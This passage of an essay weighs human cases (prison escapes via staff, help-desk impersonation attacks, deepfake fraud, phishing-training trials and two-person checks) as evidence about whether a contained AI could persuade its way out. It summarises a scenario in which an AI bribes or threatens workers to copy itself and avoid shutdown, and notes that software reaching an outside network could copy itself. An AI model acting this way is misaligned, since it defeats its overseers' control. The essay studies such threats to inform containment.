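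It is unclear whether Casey White persuaded her to help him. The sheriff said she was one of the last people he would have suspected. An officer who questioned White afterwards believed that he had planned to kill her once they reached the mountains, according to ABC News' *'Catch Us If You Can'* (2023). His lawyers denied this and said he loved her, and the defence had earlier suggested that she was in charge of the escape. If they simply fell in love, we can learn little from the case about his powers of persuasion. If he deceived her about his feelings, he manipulated her very successfully, but it took hundreds of hours if the calls lasted even half an hour each.

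As far as anyone knows, Vicky White was no more committed to the escape in its early stages than Mitchell had been. The larger difference was in their jobs. Mitchell could bring in tools but had no power to release anyone, while White supervised the jail and could send guards elsewhere. The jail required a second escort to prevent this, and one with no reason to do White a favour would probably have stopped her, but her rank made the rule easy to ignore.

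### What prison staff learn about manipulation

Bud Allen and Diana Bosta's *Games Criminals Play* (1981), a handbook for prison staff, describes a sequence much like Mitchell's. Prisoners watch the staff, choose someone who seems lonely or lax, and offer sympathy. Then they ask for a trivial favour that breaks a rule. Once the employee has done it, they can threaten to report the violation unless the employee does something worse. Allen and Bosta advise staff to refuse the first small favour and tell a supervisor about the request.

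The threat changes the method from persuasion to blackmail partway through, because the prisoner no longer needs charm once the employee has something to hide. Mitchell described herself as someone who "got caught up in something she couldn't get out of", although she seems to have feared violence more than exposure.

Some prisoners in these relationships aren't following a plan. The criminologist Robert Worley and his colleagues interviewed 32 Texas prisoners who had formed improper relationships with staff. Some wanted money or contraband and some enjoyed causing trouble, but others wanted a lasting romance. Like the handbook, these interviews describe approaches that worked, so they can't show how many employees refused. After Prell's arrest, New York's Inspector General recommended more training on manipulation for civilian staff. Researchers have run controlled trials of similar training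 in other workplaces.

### El Chapo's money

Joaquín Guzmán, the Mexican drug lord known as El Chapo, escaped from maximum-security prisons in 2001 and 2015. In *The El Chapo model of AI containment*, Chris Said (2023) uses him to answer people who ask how software confined to a computer could do much damage. Said writes that while in prison, Guzmán led his cartel through surrogates, bribed "nearly everyone" and ordered the murder of a guard who tried to thwart him.

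Said imagines companies giving AI systems control of their finances, and even some of their physical security, because this raises profits. In this scenario, one system needs a worker's help to copy itself, so it bribes or threatens the worker, then uses its first few loyalists to recruit or intimidate more. By the time anyone thinks of switching it off, it may have too many helpers and copies for that to work.

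He also argues that companies guard AI less closely than Mexico guarded Guzmán. Only a few people could talk to Guzmán, and he couldn't read the internet or be copied. But anyone on the internet can start a conversation with a chatbot, AI systems have been trained on most of it, and anyone can copy a model whose developer has published its weights, the numbers that make it work. These points about access hold even if the AI is no more persuasive than a car salesman.

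The case is less impressive as a feat of intelligence. Forum readers pointed out that Guzmán already had money and connections when he arrived in prison. His brother ran the business in his absence, and associates brought in suitcases of cash for the guards. One reader fairly replied that managing a network full of enemies takes a kind of intelligence. But a guard who takes a cartel's money, knowing what it does to people who refuse, has been both paid and threatened, and an equally clever prisoner without a cartel could not have done either.

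So Said's model works only if the AI already controls money or can have people hurt. In his scenario, the company gives the AI both before it has bribed anyone. That is a reason to be careful about what AI systems control, almost regardless of how well they argue.

Another reader offered a better example of persuasion. Sergei Nechayev, a Russian revolutionary imprisoned in St Petersburg in the 1870s, won over enough of his guards to exchange messages with a terrorist group outside, even though the guards risked severe punishment. He never escaped. According to the reader, this was because the group was busy planning to assassinate the tsar and did not want a prison break to interfere. This is a single famous case from a century and a half ago, and nobody knows how many other revolutionaries tried the same thing and failed.

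### How often prisoners escape

Culp (2005), in *Frequency and Characteristics of Prison Escapes in the United States*, estimated that about 1.4% of American prisoners escaped each year between 1988 and 1998, or 140 per 10,000. Of these escapes, 88.5% were from minimum-security facilities, where a prisoner may be able to walk away. The other escapes came to about 16 a year per 10,000 prisoners at all security levels. Culp also found that the escape rate was slowly declining. Prison Legal News' *Prison Escapes and Killings Down* reports that an earlier survey counted 7,903 escapes in 1984 and 5,793 in 1991, although the number of prisoners was growing.

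Some state systems had far lower escape rates. Lyons (2010), in *Inmate Escape Incidents 2005-2009*, reported that New York had two escapes in 2005, two in 2007, none in 2008 and one in 2009. Two escapes a year would be fewer than 0.4 per 10,000 prisoners, even with the 53,000 the state held in 2016. But Peterson and colleagues (2016), in *Escapes From Correctional Custody*, collected 503 incidents involving 611 prisoners and concluded that people overlook how frequent escapes from local jails are. The Whites' escape and two of Russell's were from jails.

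England and Wales have more detailed official figures. The table's counts come from HMPPS (2026), the prison and probation service, and cover the year to March 2026. The rates are based on the 87,342 people in prison at the end of that month (*Offender Management Statistics Bulletin, England and Wales*, 2026).

| Event | Number | Per 10,000 prisoners |
|---|---|---|
| Escape from a closed prison | 0 | 0 |
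| Escape from an escort, such as on the way to court | 14 | 1.6 |
| Walking away from an open prison | 78 | 8.9 |
| Failing to return from temporary release | 51 | 5.8 |
| Release in error by the service itself | 192 | 22 |

Escapes have been rare in other years too, with four or fewer prisoners escaping from closed prisons in every year since the one ending in March 2005. Only two Category A prisoners, who are held under the tightest security, have escaped from prisons or escorts in 29 years.

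For every prisoner who escaped in the latest year, the service released nearly 14 by mistake. Staff mislaid warrants, miscalculated sentences or failed to act on recall notices. The official count excludes cases where the prisoner or someone else deliberately contributed to the error, so it would not include a forged bail order like Moore's. The figure of 192 will probably rise, as the previous year's count rose from 258 to 312 when the service discovered more cases. Unless far more prisoners did nothing than planned an escape, a prisoner who did nothing was much more likely to get out early than one who set out to trick or overpower an escort.

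The number of escapes that involve staff is much less clear. American authorities do not record escapes in a standard form, as Culp complained, and an employee who helps has good reason to hide it. In England and Wales, the latest total of 14 escapes sets an upper limit. Even if staff had knowingly helped in all of them, which is very unlikely, that would be 1.6 cases per 10,000 prisoners.

### Do low escape rates show that persuasion fails?

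The forum argument that people can contain a human-level mind is based on the premise that prisoners generally fail to talk their way out. The escape rates support that premise, but they are rates per prisoner, not per attempt.

Most prisoners will be released eventually and would risk a longer sentence by trying to escape. Nobody knows how many seriously try to talk an officer into releasing them. The official figures for England and Wales in the latest year would be the same whether 20 or 2,000 prisoners had tried this and failed. The 95% confidence interval for their success rate would run from 0 to about 17% with 20 attempts, but only to about 0.2% with 2,000.

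Escapes are also rare partly because of walls, though people tend to credit the guards' strength of character. Matt and Sweat had help from two employees and still had to get through steel, brick and a steam pipe. If Mitchell's consent had been enough to open the gate, they could have left months earlier. Courthouse News' *Watchdog Slams Officials for NY Prison Escape* reports that Clinton went about 150 years without an escape. Its staff were evidently not immune to persuasion all that time, since investigators found widespread smuggling by guards and other employees.

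Prisoners obtain contraband far more often than they escape. In the latest year, HMPPS recorded 26,630 finds of drugs and 11,916 finds of mobile phones, or about one phone find for every seven prisoners, while no prisoner escaped across a prison perimeter. These figures don't measure staff corruption, because visitors and drones also bring things in and searches miss some of what arrives. Palmer's pliers and Prell's beef jerky are also examples of contraband. Staff who would never help a prisoner escape may still do him a small favour, particularly when he has something to offer.

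A human prisoner who gets a phone still has to get out of the building, although Moore used his phone to arrange that. An AI might need only the equivalent of the phone, because software that reaches an outside network can copy itself there without anyone letting it out. The prison record is reassuring about requests that require several people's cooperation and a physical breach, but much less so about requests that one employee can grant in a minute.

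Clinton, unlike the Texas prison that isolated Russell, also had prisoners working in a tailor shop with production to keep up, so Mitchell spent her working days among them. She had a long-standing reputation for getting too close to prisoners. The supervisor who nevertheless put her in charge of the shop testified that staff shortages and "production pressures left her no option".

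## Social engineering by telephone and video call

Kevin Mitnick, an American hacker whom the FBI arrested in 1995, often got into company computers by telephoning an employee who could grant his request in a few minutes. In 2000 he told a US Senate committee that he rarely needed a technical attack because this worked so well. His memoir *Ghost in the Wires* (2011) describes a call to Motorola in which he posed as a colleague and asked for the source code of a mobile phone. When the company's network blocked the transfer, the employee helping him went to a security manager, who lent her his own password. Mitnick is the main source for his own stories, as Abagnale is for his, but there is better evidence for more recent attacks, including recorded calls and testimony to Parliament.

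### Why a pretext works

The employee at Motorola thought she was doing her job. If Mitnick had told her that he was a stranger who wanted the company's secrets, he would have had to be extraordinarily persuasive. The pretext made his request seem routine, so he only needed her not to check who he was.

Checking callers is also socially awkward. Suppose a help desk gets 1,000 requests for new passwords a month, and all but one are genuine. An agent who questions every caller irritates 999 colleagues who are in a hurry to get back to work, and may never find out which caller was the impostor. Supervisors will hear about the delays, but they probably won't notice a skipped check unless it leads to a break-in. Questioning a caller who claims high rank is even more awkward, as Judge Bacon found when a supposed federal judge rang her about Russell.

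The check costs the company little compared with the loss it can prevent. If it takes one minute and the agent's time costs $30 an hour, each check costs 50 cents. The American company Clorox says one break-in cost it $380 million, enough to pay for 760 million checks. But the agent has to put up with the awkwardness of asking, and the company bears nearly all of the loss if nobody asks.

### The calls to Clorox's help desk

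In July 2025 Clorox sued Cognizant, the services company it had hired to run its help desk, over a cyberattack on 11 August 2023. The Record's *Clorox lawsuit says help-desk contractors handed over passwords in 2023 cyberattack* describes each alleged call.

A caller posing as an employee asked a help desk agent for a new password for Okta, a service that staff used to log in. The agent suggested connecting to the company's private network first, but the caller claimed to have no password for that either, and the agent reset both passwords. The caller then reported trouble with multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity such as a code sent to a phone, and the agent reset that too. Later that day, the help desk reset the authentication and the Okta login again, and changed the phone number that received the codes.

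The intruder used this account to explore the network and find an IT security employee, then got into that person's account, which had much wider access, through more calls to the help desk. Clorox says it discovered the intrusion after three hours, but it had to take its systems offline, pause manufacturing and process orders by hand.

Clorox says the help desk never verified the caller's identity. Under Clorox's rules, agents were to use an automated verification tool or, if it was unavailable, ask for the caller's username and manager's name. Insurance Journal's *Lawsuit Says Clorox Hackers Got Passwords Simply by Asking* (2025) reports that the suit includes three partial transcripts in which staff comply without asking such questions.

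The questions alone might not have stopped a well-prepared impostor, who could have learned a manager's name beforehand. Clorox also required agents to email the employee and the manager after a reset, but says they didn't. Those emails might have been more useful, because the real employee would have known the request was false.

Cognizant replied that Clorox had hired it for a narrow range of help-desk services, which it had "reasonably performed", and called Clorox's own security system "inept". In March 2026 a California judge dismissed a claim of intentional misrepresentation but let most of the suit continue (Atkins, 2026, *Cognizant Must Face Clorox's $380M Suit Over Login Sharing*). Clorox's account is still an allegation, although it rests partly on recordings.

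If the account is accurate, the caller needed some nerve and some knowledge of how companies manage logins, but hardly any skill in argument. Clorox has a reason to make the attack sound easy, since it wants to show that Cognizant was careless. Cognizant's reply also has some merit, because a company with thousands of employees should expect somebody to be fooled eventually and can limit the damage from one stolen account.

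### Two retailers in the same month

Two British retailers, Marks & Spencer (M&S) and the Co-op, suffered similar attacks in April 2025. In the Business and Trade Sub-Committee's *Oral evidence* (2025), M&S's chairman, Archie Norman, told MPs that the company's attackers got in through "sophisticated impersonation", using a real person's details, and that their point of entry involved a third party. M&S expected the attack to reduce its profit by £300 million, before insurance and other recoveries.

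Norman had an incentive to make the impostor seem brilliant, because a company looks better if it was fooled by someone brilliant. Clorox had the opposite incentive. Knowing someone's personal details takes research, but it is weak evidence of exceptional intelligence.

He also pointed out that 50,000 people worked on M&S's systems and that an attacker had to be lucky with only one of them. If each had an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of falling for a trick, an attacker who tried all 50,000 would have a 99% chance of fooling at least one. In practice, somebody would probably raise the alarm long before the last attempt. But even a few dozen attempts are more than most prisoners could make.

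In the second part of the Business and Trade Sub-Committee's *Oral evidence* (2025), the Co-op's technology chief, Rob Elsey, testified that the Co-op did ask security questions, but the impostor answered several correctly and got an employee's account reset. The attackers began to misuse the account about an hour later, and the Co-op's software restricted it and alerted the security team within minutes.

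| | M&S | Co-op |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers got in | 17 April | 25 April |
| Company noticed | 19 April | 25 April, within minutes of the first misuse |
| Online shopping | Closed for weeks | Continued |
| Recovery | Months | About two weeks for the main affected systems |

Despite the Co-op's defences, the attackers copied members' names, contact details and dates of birth. They returned some days later through software they had left on the network, but the Co-op blocked it before it could download ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays. The Co-op had also divided its network into separate zones, which was harder for M&S to do because it had a mixture of old and new systems.

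Attackers fooled both companies at the first step, so resistance to persuasion can't explain why the Co-op recovered faster. Its monitoring and divided network probably explain the difference, though the evidence comes from executives defending their own companies, and the attackers may not have tried equally hard at both. A much faster attacker might also have done more damage before the software reacted.

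### Who made the calls

Investigators have linked many of these attacks to Scattered Spider, a loose group of English-speaking criminals who often pose as employees to deceive help desks. The link to Clorox is unconfirmed, according to SecurityWeek. The group is best known for its September 2023 attack on MGM Resorts, which runs casinos in Las Vegas. MGM put the damage at about $100 million. The attackers reportedly boasted that they had found an employee on LinkedIn and got in with a ten-minute call to the help desk, but their boast is weak evidence of how they did it.

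Many of the suspects are young. Police arrested four people aged 17 to 20 over the attacks on M&S, the Co-op and the department store Harrods (Krebs, 2025, *UK Arrests Four in ‘Scattered Spider’ Ransom Group*). In July 2026 the US Justice Department announced the extradition of another teenager (Muncaster, 2026, *Alleged Scattered Spider Member Extradited to US*).

The best-documented case is an attack on Transport for London in August 2024, which also began with social engineering of a help desk, according to Computer Weekly's *Scattered Spider hackers sentenced over TfL attack*. Owen Flowers and Thalha Jubair pleaded guilty in June 2026, aged 18 and 20, so Flowers was 16 or 17 at the time of the attack and Jubair was 18 or 19. The National Crime Agency reported that a judge sentenced each of them to five and a half years. The judge found that "selfish bravado" was part of their motive,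 according to Infosecurity Magazine (2026).

*Scattered Spider Hackers Plead Guilty on Day 1 of Trial* (Krebs, 2026) cites unnamed sources who said that Flowers spoke to the media for the group after the casino attacks, when he was about 16. Nobody has proved this in court. Jubair, at 15, reportedly sold fake emergency requests for customers' data, which were sent to technology companies from hacked police and government email accounts. The requests supposedly concerned matters of life and death that couldn't wait for a court order. Like Moore's bail email, they worked because the recipients were used to obeying that kind of authority.

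US prosecutors accuse Jubair and others of 120 intrusions involving 47 American organisations, whose owners and insurers had reason to spend heavily on security. The organisations paid at least $115 million in ransom. If the accusations are true, the group was very effective without the decades of experience that a great salesman or diplomat has.

Teenagers can be exceptionally bright, and no test scores are public, so their youth doesn't show that they were of ordinary intelligence. They also had technical knowledge, a division of labour and plenty of practice. The police may have caught the most careless members, so those in court may not be typical of the group. But nothing in the public record suggests that any of them could have persuaded an agent who knew who they really were.

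### Two false executives

Criminals can also use AI to imitate a particular person's face or voice. In early 2024 an employee in the Hong Kong office of Arup, a British engineering firm, received a message that seemed to come from the company's chief financial officer and mentioned a secret transaction. The employee suspected fraud, but then joined a video call in which the finance chief and several colleagues were all faked. The employee made 15 transfers totalling about $25 million, and discovered the fraud only after contacting head office.

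Hong Kong police said that the criminals had made the fakes from public recordings, and that the figures on the screen gave orders but hardly interacted with the employee. The employee had rightly doubted the message but took the video call as confirmation, even though the same criminals had arranged it. Russell's employer made a similar mistake when it called his references on numbers he had supplied.

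In July 2024 a manager at Ferrari received messages and then a phone call from someone posing as the chief executive, Benedetto Vigna. The caller asked for help with a confidential acquisition and imitated Vigna's southern Italian accent well. The manager noticed something slightly mechanical in the voice and asked for the title of a book Vigna had recommended a few days earlier, and the caller hung up.

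The Ferrari caller failed in a live conversation, while Arup's attackers succeeded with hardly any conversation. These are only two cases, but they don't fit the idea that the more skilful talker wins. The Ferrari manager's question also worked better than the Co-op's security questions, probably because the answer was recent and private, and so hard to prepare. However, the manager might not have asked it if the imitation had been perfect. Companies that rely on staff becoming suspicious will be more vulnerable once the fakes improve.

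### The strip-search hoaxes

The password resets and transfers were normal parts of the victims' jobs, but a series of hoaxes in the United States involved requests far outside normal duties. Over about a decade from 1994, a man telephoned restaurants and grocery shops, mostly in small towns, and claimed to be a police officer. He persuaded managers to strip-search employees and, in at least two cases, a customer. People reported more than 70 such calls in 30 states.

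In 2004 a call to a McDonald's in Mount Washington, Kentucky, lasted more than three hours, and the caller's escalating demands led to a sexual assault on an 18-year-old employee. Police then arrested a man in Florida, but a jury acquitted him of all charges. Police suspected him of other calls, but prosecutors never charged him with them. Police reported that the calls stopped after his arrest.

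These calls come closer to "truly hypnotic" persuasion than the other cases so far, because an unseen stranger got ordinary people to do things they would normally have found appalling. The caller did this without money to offer or a long relationship, which is evidence that people can be persuaded to do more than small favours for someone they have only just met.

His method worked because the managers believed they were helping the police, so refusing seemed risky and the responsibility seemed to be someone else's. Psychologists have studied this kind of obedience in controlled experiments. The managers also expected to lose nothing by complying, although some later lost their jobs or faced criminal charges. In Caplan's example, by contrast, ten words would have to make him kill himself, and he would know exactly what he would lose by complying.

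Other hoaxers succeeded by claiming authority. Pranknet, an online group with more than 100 members, posed as fire-alarm companies and hotel managers and convinced hotel and restaurant staff to do more than $60,000 of damage. Several members could do this, so it evidently didn't take a uniquely gifted caller.

The strip-search caller's success rate is unknown, because managers who hung up on him had little reason to tell anyone. If one man made all 70 reported calls, and also made one failed call a day for ten years, he would have succeeded about 2% of the time. If he failed only 70 times, his rate would have been 50%.

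### How a call-back check defeats a pretext

The Kentucky call ended after a maintenance worker refused to take part. The manager then phoned her boss, who the caller had claimed was on another line, and learned that her boss had been asleep. This call-back check took a minute or two to expose a deception that had lasted for hours.

To check a request, a help desk agent ends the call and rings the employee at the number in the company's own records, ignoring any number the caller gave. If the request was false, the real employee says so. Charm, quick wit, perfect mimicry and better answers don't help an impostor at this stage, because the agent is talking to the employee instead.

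At Arup, too, the fraud came to light when the employee contacted head office, but by then the money had gone. The employee could have made that check just as easily before the first of the 15 transfers.

A call-back check works only if the call reaches the right person, and criminals can sometimes redirect it. US prosecutors say that Jubair helped run a group that tricked employees of phone companies and then redirected customers' calls and texts to its own devices. Similarly, after the alleged change of phone number at Clorox, anyone who called the new number to check a request would have reached the intruder. A firm can reduce this risk by confirming important requests with a second person, such as the employee's manager.

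The check also depends on the agent making the call. An impostor who can't pass the check can still try to talk the agent out of calling, for example by pleading an emergency, and a better persuader would have an advantage here. A company can remove much of that advantage by setting up its software so that no agent can complete a reset until someone else confirms it. The impostor would then have to fool at least two people, including one who never spoke to the impostor and has no reason to hurry.

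Such checks may protect a particular company or AI laboratory much better than they protect society as a whole, because an attacker who can choose among thousands of companies can look for one that doesn't use them.

### The calls that failed

Hardly anyone has counted failed calls. Prosecutors list successful intrusions, and companies rarely announce that an agent refused to reset a password. The Ferrari attempt became news because the company is famous, the caller imitated Vigna's voice and the manager asked a clever question.

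The cases show that a caller not known to be exceptionally intelligent can deceive someone who doesn't check, and that one simple question can defeat a convincing performance. They can't show how often either happens, or how much more often intelligent callers succeed than others.

Help desks often record their calls, so a company could look for requests its agents refused. It still wouldn't know how many of those callers were impostors, because agents also refuse real employees who forget their details. Researchers can avoid this problem by making the false requests themselves, as they have done in trials of staff training.

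## Experiments on training people to resist

In a 1966 experiment, the psychiatrist Charles Hofling and his colleagues had a stranger phone hospital nurses, claim to be a doctor, and tell each nurse to give a patient 20 mg of a drug she didn't know. The box listed a maximum dose of 10 mg, though the drug was a harmless fake. Of the 22 nurses who took the call, 21 set out to obey, and a researcher stopped them before they reached the patient.

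Every nurse had good grounds to refuse. According to Simply Psychology's *Hofling Hospital Experiment (1966)*, she had never met the caller, hospital rules did not allow telephone orders for medication, the drug was not on the ward's list, and the dose was twice the maximum. When the researchers asked 33 other nurses what they would do, 31 said they would refuse. The nurses who had obeyed explained that doctors often gave orders by telephone and became seriously annoyed if nobody carried them out.

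Steven Rank and Cardell Jacobson tried a similar order in 1977, but with Valium, a drug the nurses knew well, and they let the nurses talk to their colleagues. Only 2 of 18 obeyed, according to *Hofling et al. (1966)*, a set of student revision cards from Get Revising. Both samples are small, but the 95% confidence intervals for the obedience rate are about 77% to nearly 100% in the first experiment and 1% to 35% in the second, so chance can't explain the gap.

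Either change might explain it. A nurse may suppose that a doctor knows something about an unfamiliar drug that the label leaves out, but she already knows what too much Valium does. JoVE, a publisher of science videos, emphasises the chance to discuss the order with colleagues, who might notice that it is wrong. But the experiments were 11 years apart, and nurses may have become more willing to challenge doctors in the meantime. Separating the effects of the two changes would require testing four groups of nurses at the same time, one for each combination of a familiar or unfamiliar drug and working alone or with colleagues.

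A hospital can train its nurses to know a drug, or organise their work so that they have the chance to ask a colleague. A company that wants to stop impostors has the same two options, and more recent experiments have tested both.

### Strangers asking for keys

Jan-Willem Bullée, a researcher at the University of Twente in the Netherlands, sent 31 people round the university's offices to ask employees for their office keys. The visitors were strangers to the employees and followed a script. Some employees had earlier received a warning about social engineering and advice on how to respond. In the first round, with 118 employees, 62.5% of unwarned employees handed over their key, compared with 37% of warned employees. Bullée later added more unwarned employees, which lowered their rate to 59%, according to the University of Twente's *PhD Defence Jan-Willem Bullee* (2017).

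The warning helped a lot, although more than a third of the people who received it still gave a stranger their key. In the first round, it reduced the share who did so by 25.5 percentage points (95% confidence interval roughly 8 to 43). University of Twente's *UT researcher attacks colleagues* (2017) reports that some employees handed over a whole key ring, including the keys to their home and car. Beforehand, 97% of the staff interviewed had said they would never give their key to a stranger. They predicted their own behavior poorly, as did Hofling's nurses and the gatekeepers who were sure they couldn't lose an AI-box game.

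Half of the visitors also claimed some authority, which made no detectable difference. That is surprising given Hofling's result, but a polite request may have been enough for most people willing to hand over a key at all.

### How long a warning lasts

*Telephone-based social engineering attacks*, by Bullée, Montoya and colleagues, describes a second experiment, in which four students telephoned 48 academics at the same university. The caller said that the academic's computer was sending out spam, that this was nothing to be ashamed of, and that they could fix it together in a few minutes. The academic only had to download and run a program from an unfamiliar website. Some departments had received a leaflet about telephone scams one week earlier, others two weeks earlier, and the rest not at all. The leaflet came with a card holder printed with the words "Beware of scams. Verify all requests.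 Report all incidents."

Without the leaflet, 12 of 26 people installed the program (46%). One week after the leaflet, 1 of 11 did (9%), but after two weeks, 6 of 11 did (55%).

The warning seems to wear off within two weeks, but the groups are tiny. If the delay made no difference, there would still be about a 6% chance, by an exact test, of a gap as large as the one between the one-week and two-week groups. The researchers also moved anyone who couldn't remember the leaflet into the unwarned group. This weakens the comparison between warned and unwarned people, because people who remember leaflets may be more careful in general. But it also means that the six people who installed the program after two weeks did so despite remembering the warning.

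Other evidence also suggests that warnings fade, though not always so quickly. The San Diego researchers discussed below reviewed earlier studies in which people did better on security quizzes straight after training, but the gain had vanished after four or five months, or after one month in one study. Harris, Derakhshan and Carlsson told 186 people at a university to expect a scam call within three months, then called them, using 27 different scripts. A large fraction still fell for it. These researchers suggest that a live conversation makes people feel they must answer quickly, whereas an email gives them time to think.

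In CREST's *Psychological manipulation*, Bullée recommends regular training with new material. He doubts that repeating the same warning will keep working and says it could even be counterproductive.

None of the persuaders in Bullée's experiments needed exceptional ability. The four telephone callers' success rates did not detectably differ, which is unsurprising since they all read the same script. For the same reason, the experiments can't show how much better a brilliant caller would do by improvising.

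### Nearly 20,000 hospital employees

Many companies train staff by sending them fake phishing emails. Phishing means posing as a trustworthy sender to trick people into clicking a dangerous link or revealing a password. In a method called embedded training, an employee who clicks the link in a test email sees a web page explaining the mistake.

*Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, by Ho, Mirian and colleagues, reports an eight-month experiment in 2023 on 19,789 employees of UC San Diego Health, a large American healthcare organisation. The organisation randomly assigned each employee to one of five groups and sent everyone one test email a month, drawn from a set of ten. Employees who clicked saw different kinds of training page in four of the groups and only an error message in the fifth.

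Trained employees clicked 1.7 percentage points less often than untrained ones, so training prevented about one click for every 59 emails. The choice of email made far more difference. Only 1.8% of recipients clicked on a message about a suspended Outlook account, but 30.8% clicked on one about a change in holiday policy. Training hardly helped against the holiday email, which about 31% of people clicked on in both the trained groups and the untrained one.

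Both emails came from a security company's library of templates, and one was 17 times as effective as the other. A persuader who can predict which message will work, or send enough messages to find out, gains much more from using the better message than they lose to this training. In Bullée's own phishing test, addressing employees by name raised the share who gave away personal details from 19.3% to 28.9%.

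Few employees paid much attention to the training. More than half of the visits to the training pages ended within ten seconds, and employees finished only 24% of the sessions. Those who finished an interactive exercise were later 19% less likely to click than those who had started one but not finished it. Those who finished a page of plain text did no better afterwards, and those who finished several did worse, which is evidence against the explanation that people who finish training are just more careful.

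The hospital also required every employee to take a general security course once a year. Employees who had finished it in the past month clicked about as often as those who were overdue.

Proofpoint, whose platform and materials UC San Diego Health had used for the phishing tests, replied that research on how people learn made the results predictable. The company has an obvious interest in saying so, but there is independent evidence that more demanding training works better. Bullée and Junger (2020) combined earlier studies in *Social engineering* and concluded that effective programmes are fairly intensive and have a specific focus. In a dissertation at the University of Luxembourg, Chen tested two fuller courses, one based on role play, and found that employees who took either reported more test emails than untrained colleagues did. The San Diego trial shows that people learn very little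 from a web page most of them close within seconds, not that they can't learn to resist.

### Training that backfired, and warnings that worked

An even longer trial compared training people with putting warnings on their emails. Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun (2021), in *Phishing in Organizations*, worked with a large company that sent eight test emails to each of 14,733 employees over 15 months. Half of the employees saw a training page if they fell for an email. Separately, two-thirds of all the employees saw each test email under a warning that it looked suspicious.

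Employees in the training group clicked 3,593 times, compared with 3,087 times in the untrained group, so training seems to have made matters slightly worse. The researchers suspect that it made people feel safe. In a later survey, 43% of the employees who remembered the training page said it made them feel safe, and 40% thought the company was protecting them from bad emails. But only 151 of the 1,000 people who received the survey completed it.

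The warnings worked much better. Employees who saw no warning clicked 3,964 times, compared with 1,427 times for those who saw a short warning and 1,289 for those who saw one with detailed reasons. The short warning therefore prevented nearly two-thirds of the clicks, and adding detailed reasons helped only a little more. The warnings worked this well partly because they appeared only on fake emails, so employees could learn that any email with a warning was fake. In normal use, a filter would also flag harmless emails and miss some dangerous ones.

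| Experiment and measure | Complied without it | Complied with it | Difference (pp) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twente, warning before a request for a key | 62.5% | 37.0% | −25.5 |
| Twente, leaflet one week before a call | 46% | 9% | −37 |
| Twente, leaflet two weeks before a call | 46% | 55% | +8 |
| San Diego, embedded training | 14% | 12% | −1.7 |
| Lain and colleagues, embedded training | 5.2% | 6.1% | +0.9 |
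| Lain and colleagues, short warning on the email | 10.1% | 3.6% | −6.5 |

The last two rows are calculated as if the company sent each group the same number of emails, which is very nearly true. The percentages at Twente are large partly because a person is harder to ignore than an email.

*Content, Nudges and Incentives* (Lain, Jost and colleagues, 2024), a later and smaller trial, helps explain why a short warning can work as well as a lesson. It tested 4,554 employees with three emails over six weeks. This time training helped a little, but a message that only threatened consequences for further mistakes helped just as much. Rewards for reporting emails made no difference, and compulsory training did not significantly improve the results of the employees who fell for phishing most easily. The paper concluded that employees mostly know what phishing is but aren't thinking about it when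 the email arrives. Training helps by reminding them, but the effect of the reminder fades over time.

If attention is the problem, a defense that doesn't depend on it is safer. Ho and colleagues recommend password managers, which fill in a password only on the website it belongs to. The program won't fill it in on a fake site, however persuasive the email, but an impatient employee could still type it in by hand.

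### One click, one report

In a large organisation, even good training leaves many people who can be fooled. Suppose an attacker emails 20 employees, each of whom has a 10% chance of clicking. The chance that at least one clicks is 1 − 0.9^20, or 88%. If training lowers each person's chance by 1.7 percentage points, to 8.3%, the attacker's chance falls only to 82%. At San Diego, 56% of employees clicked at least once in eight months, and hundreds of them had avoided seven emails before falling for the eighth.

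The same arithmetic can help the defender, who needs only one employee to report an attack. The company that worked with Lain and colleagues added a button to its email program for reporting suspicious messages. Employees used it for about 9% of the test emails, and about 10% of those reports arrived within five minutes. The researchers estimate that if a real campaign reached 100 employees, the company would receive 8 to 25 reports, very probably including one within five minutes. In the last five months of the trial, employees' reports helped identify 252 real phishing campaigns.

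Employees kept reporting throughout the 15 months, especially if a reply confirmed they had been right. So a workforce with many gullible people can still detect an attack quickly if the organisation listens to the few who notice. But five minutes may be too slow if the first person to click has already given away an important password.

### When two people must agree

Another procedural change is to require more than one person's consent to a request. Suppose an archive door has two locks, each with its own guard, and a stranger posing as a plumber has a 20% chance of fooling each guard. If the guards decide independently, the stranger has a 4% chance (0.2 × 0.2) of fooling both, even though neither guard is harder to fool than before.

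This works only if the second guard decides independently. If the first guard calls out, "He's all right, I've spoken to him," the second is judging a colleague's word rather than a stranger's story. If the second guard then agrees 70% of the time, the stranger's chance is 0.2 × 0.7, or 14%. If the second guard always agrees, the chance is 20% and the second lock is useless. Mitnick got the Motorola security manager's help through a colleague who vouched for him in this way.

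Two guards can be worse than one. If each relies on the other to be careful and becomes 50% likely to open a lock, the stranger gets in 25% of the time, compared with 20% for a single guard. Two guards are worse than one whenever each is more than about 45% likely to open a lock (the square root of 0.2).

A second guard helps more when people may report failed attempts. Suppose the stranger keeps trying, but each failure has a 10% chance of being reported, which ends the attack. With one guard, each attempt has a 20% chance of success and an 8% chance of ending in a report (0.8 × 0.1), so the stranger eventually gets in with probability 20/(20 + 8), or 71%. With two independent guards, those chances are 4% and 9.6% per attempt, and the stranger's overall chance falls to 29%. If people report half of all failed attempts, the overall chance is 33% with one guard and 8% with two.

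More guards help much less against a persuader who rarely fails:

| Chance of persuading each guard | One guard | Two independent guards | Three independent guards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20% | 4% | 0.8% |
| 50% | 50% | 25% | 12.5% |
| 90% | 90% | 81% | 73% |

If a superintelligence could persuade nearly anyone, requiring it to persuade more people would barely slow it down. The organisation would need checks that don't depend on judging what the persuader says, such as a call-back that reaches the real plumber.

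About 95% of Hofling's nurses obeyed, so by the same calculation, if two such nurses had to agree independently, both would still obey 91% of the time. It would take about 47 of them to bring the rate down to the 11% that Rank and Jacobson found. Rank and Jacobson's nurses therefore can't have resisted just because a second nurse, as likely to obey as the first, also had to agree. Either they knew enough about Valium to refuse by themselves, or talking to someone else made them think differently about the order. In Hofling's experiment, a nurse who had doubts might have refused if a colleague had shared them. Requiring people to agree independently is useful for stopping a trick that works on few people, but people who would all make the same mistake alone may do better if they talk.

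### The cost of strict checks

A second approval takes time and causes more genuine requests to fail. If two checkers each wrongly refuse 2% of genuine requests, together they refuse about 40 in every 1,000 instead of 20. This may be acceptable when an employee wants a new password, but in a hospital it could keep a patient from getting a drug in time. Texas had a similar delay after Steven Russell's escapes, when officials took three days to accept a genuine warrant.

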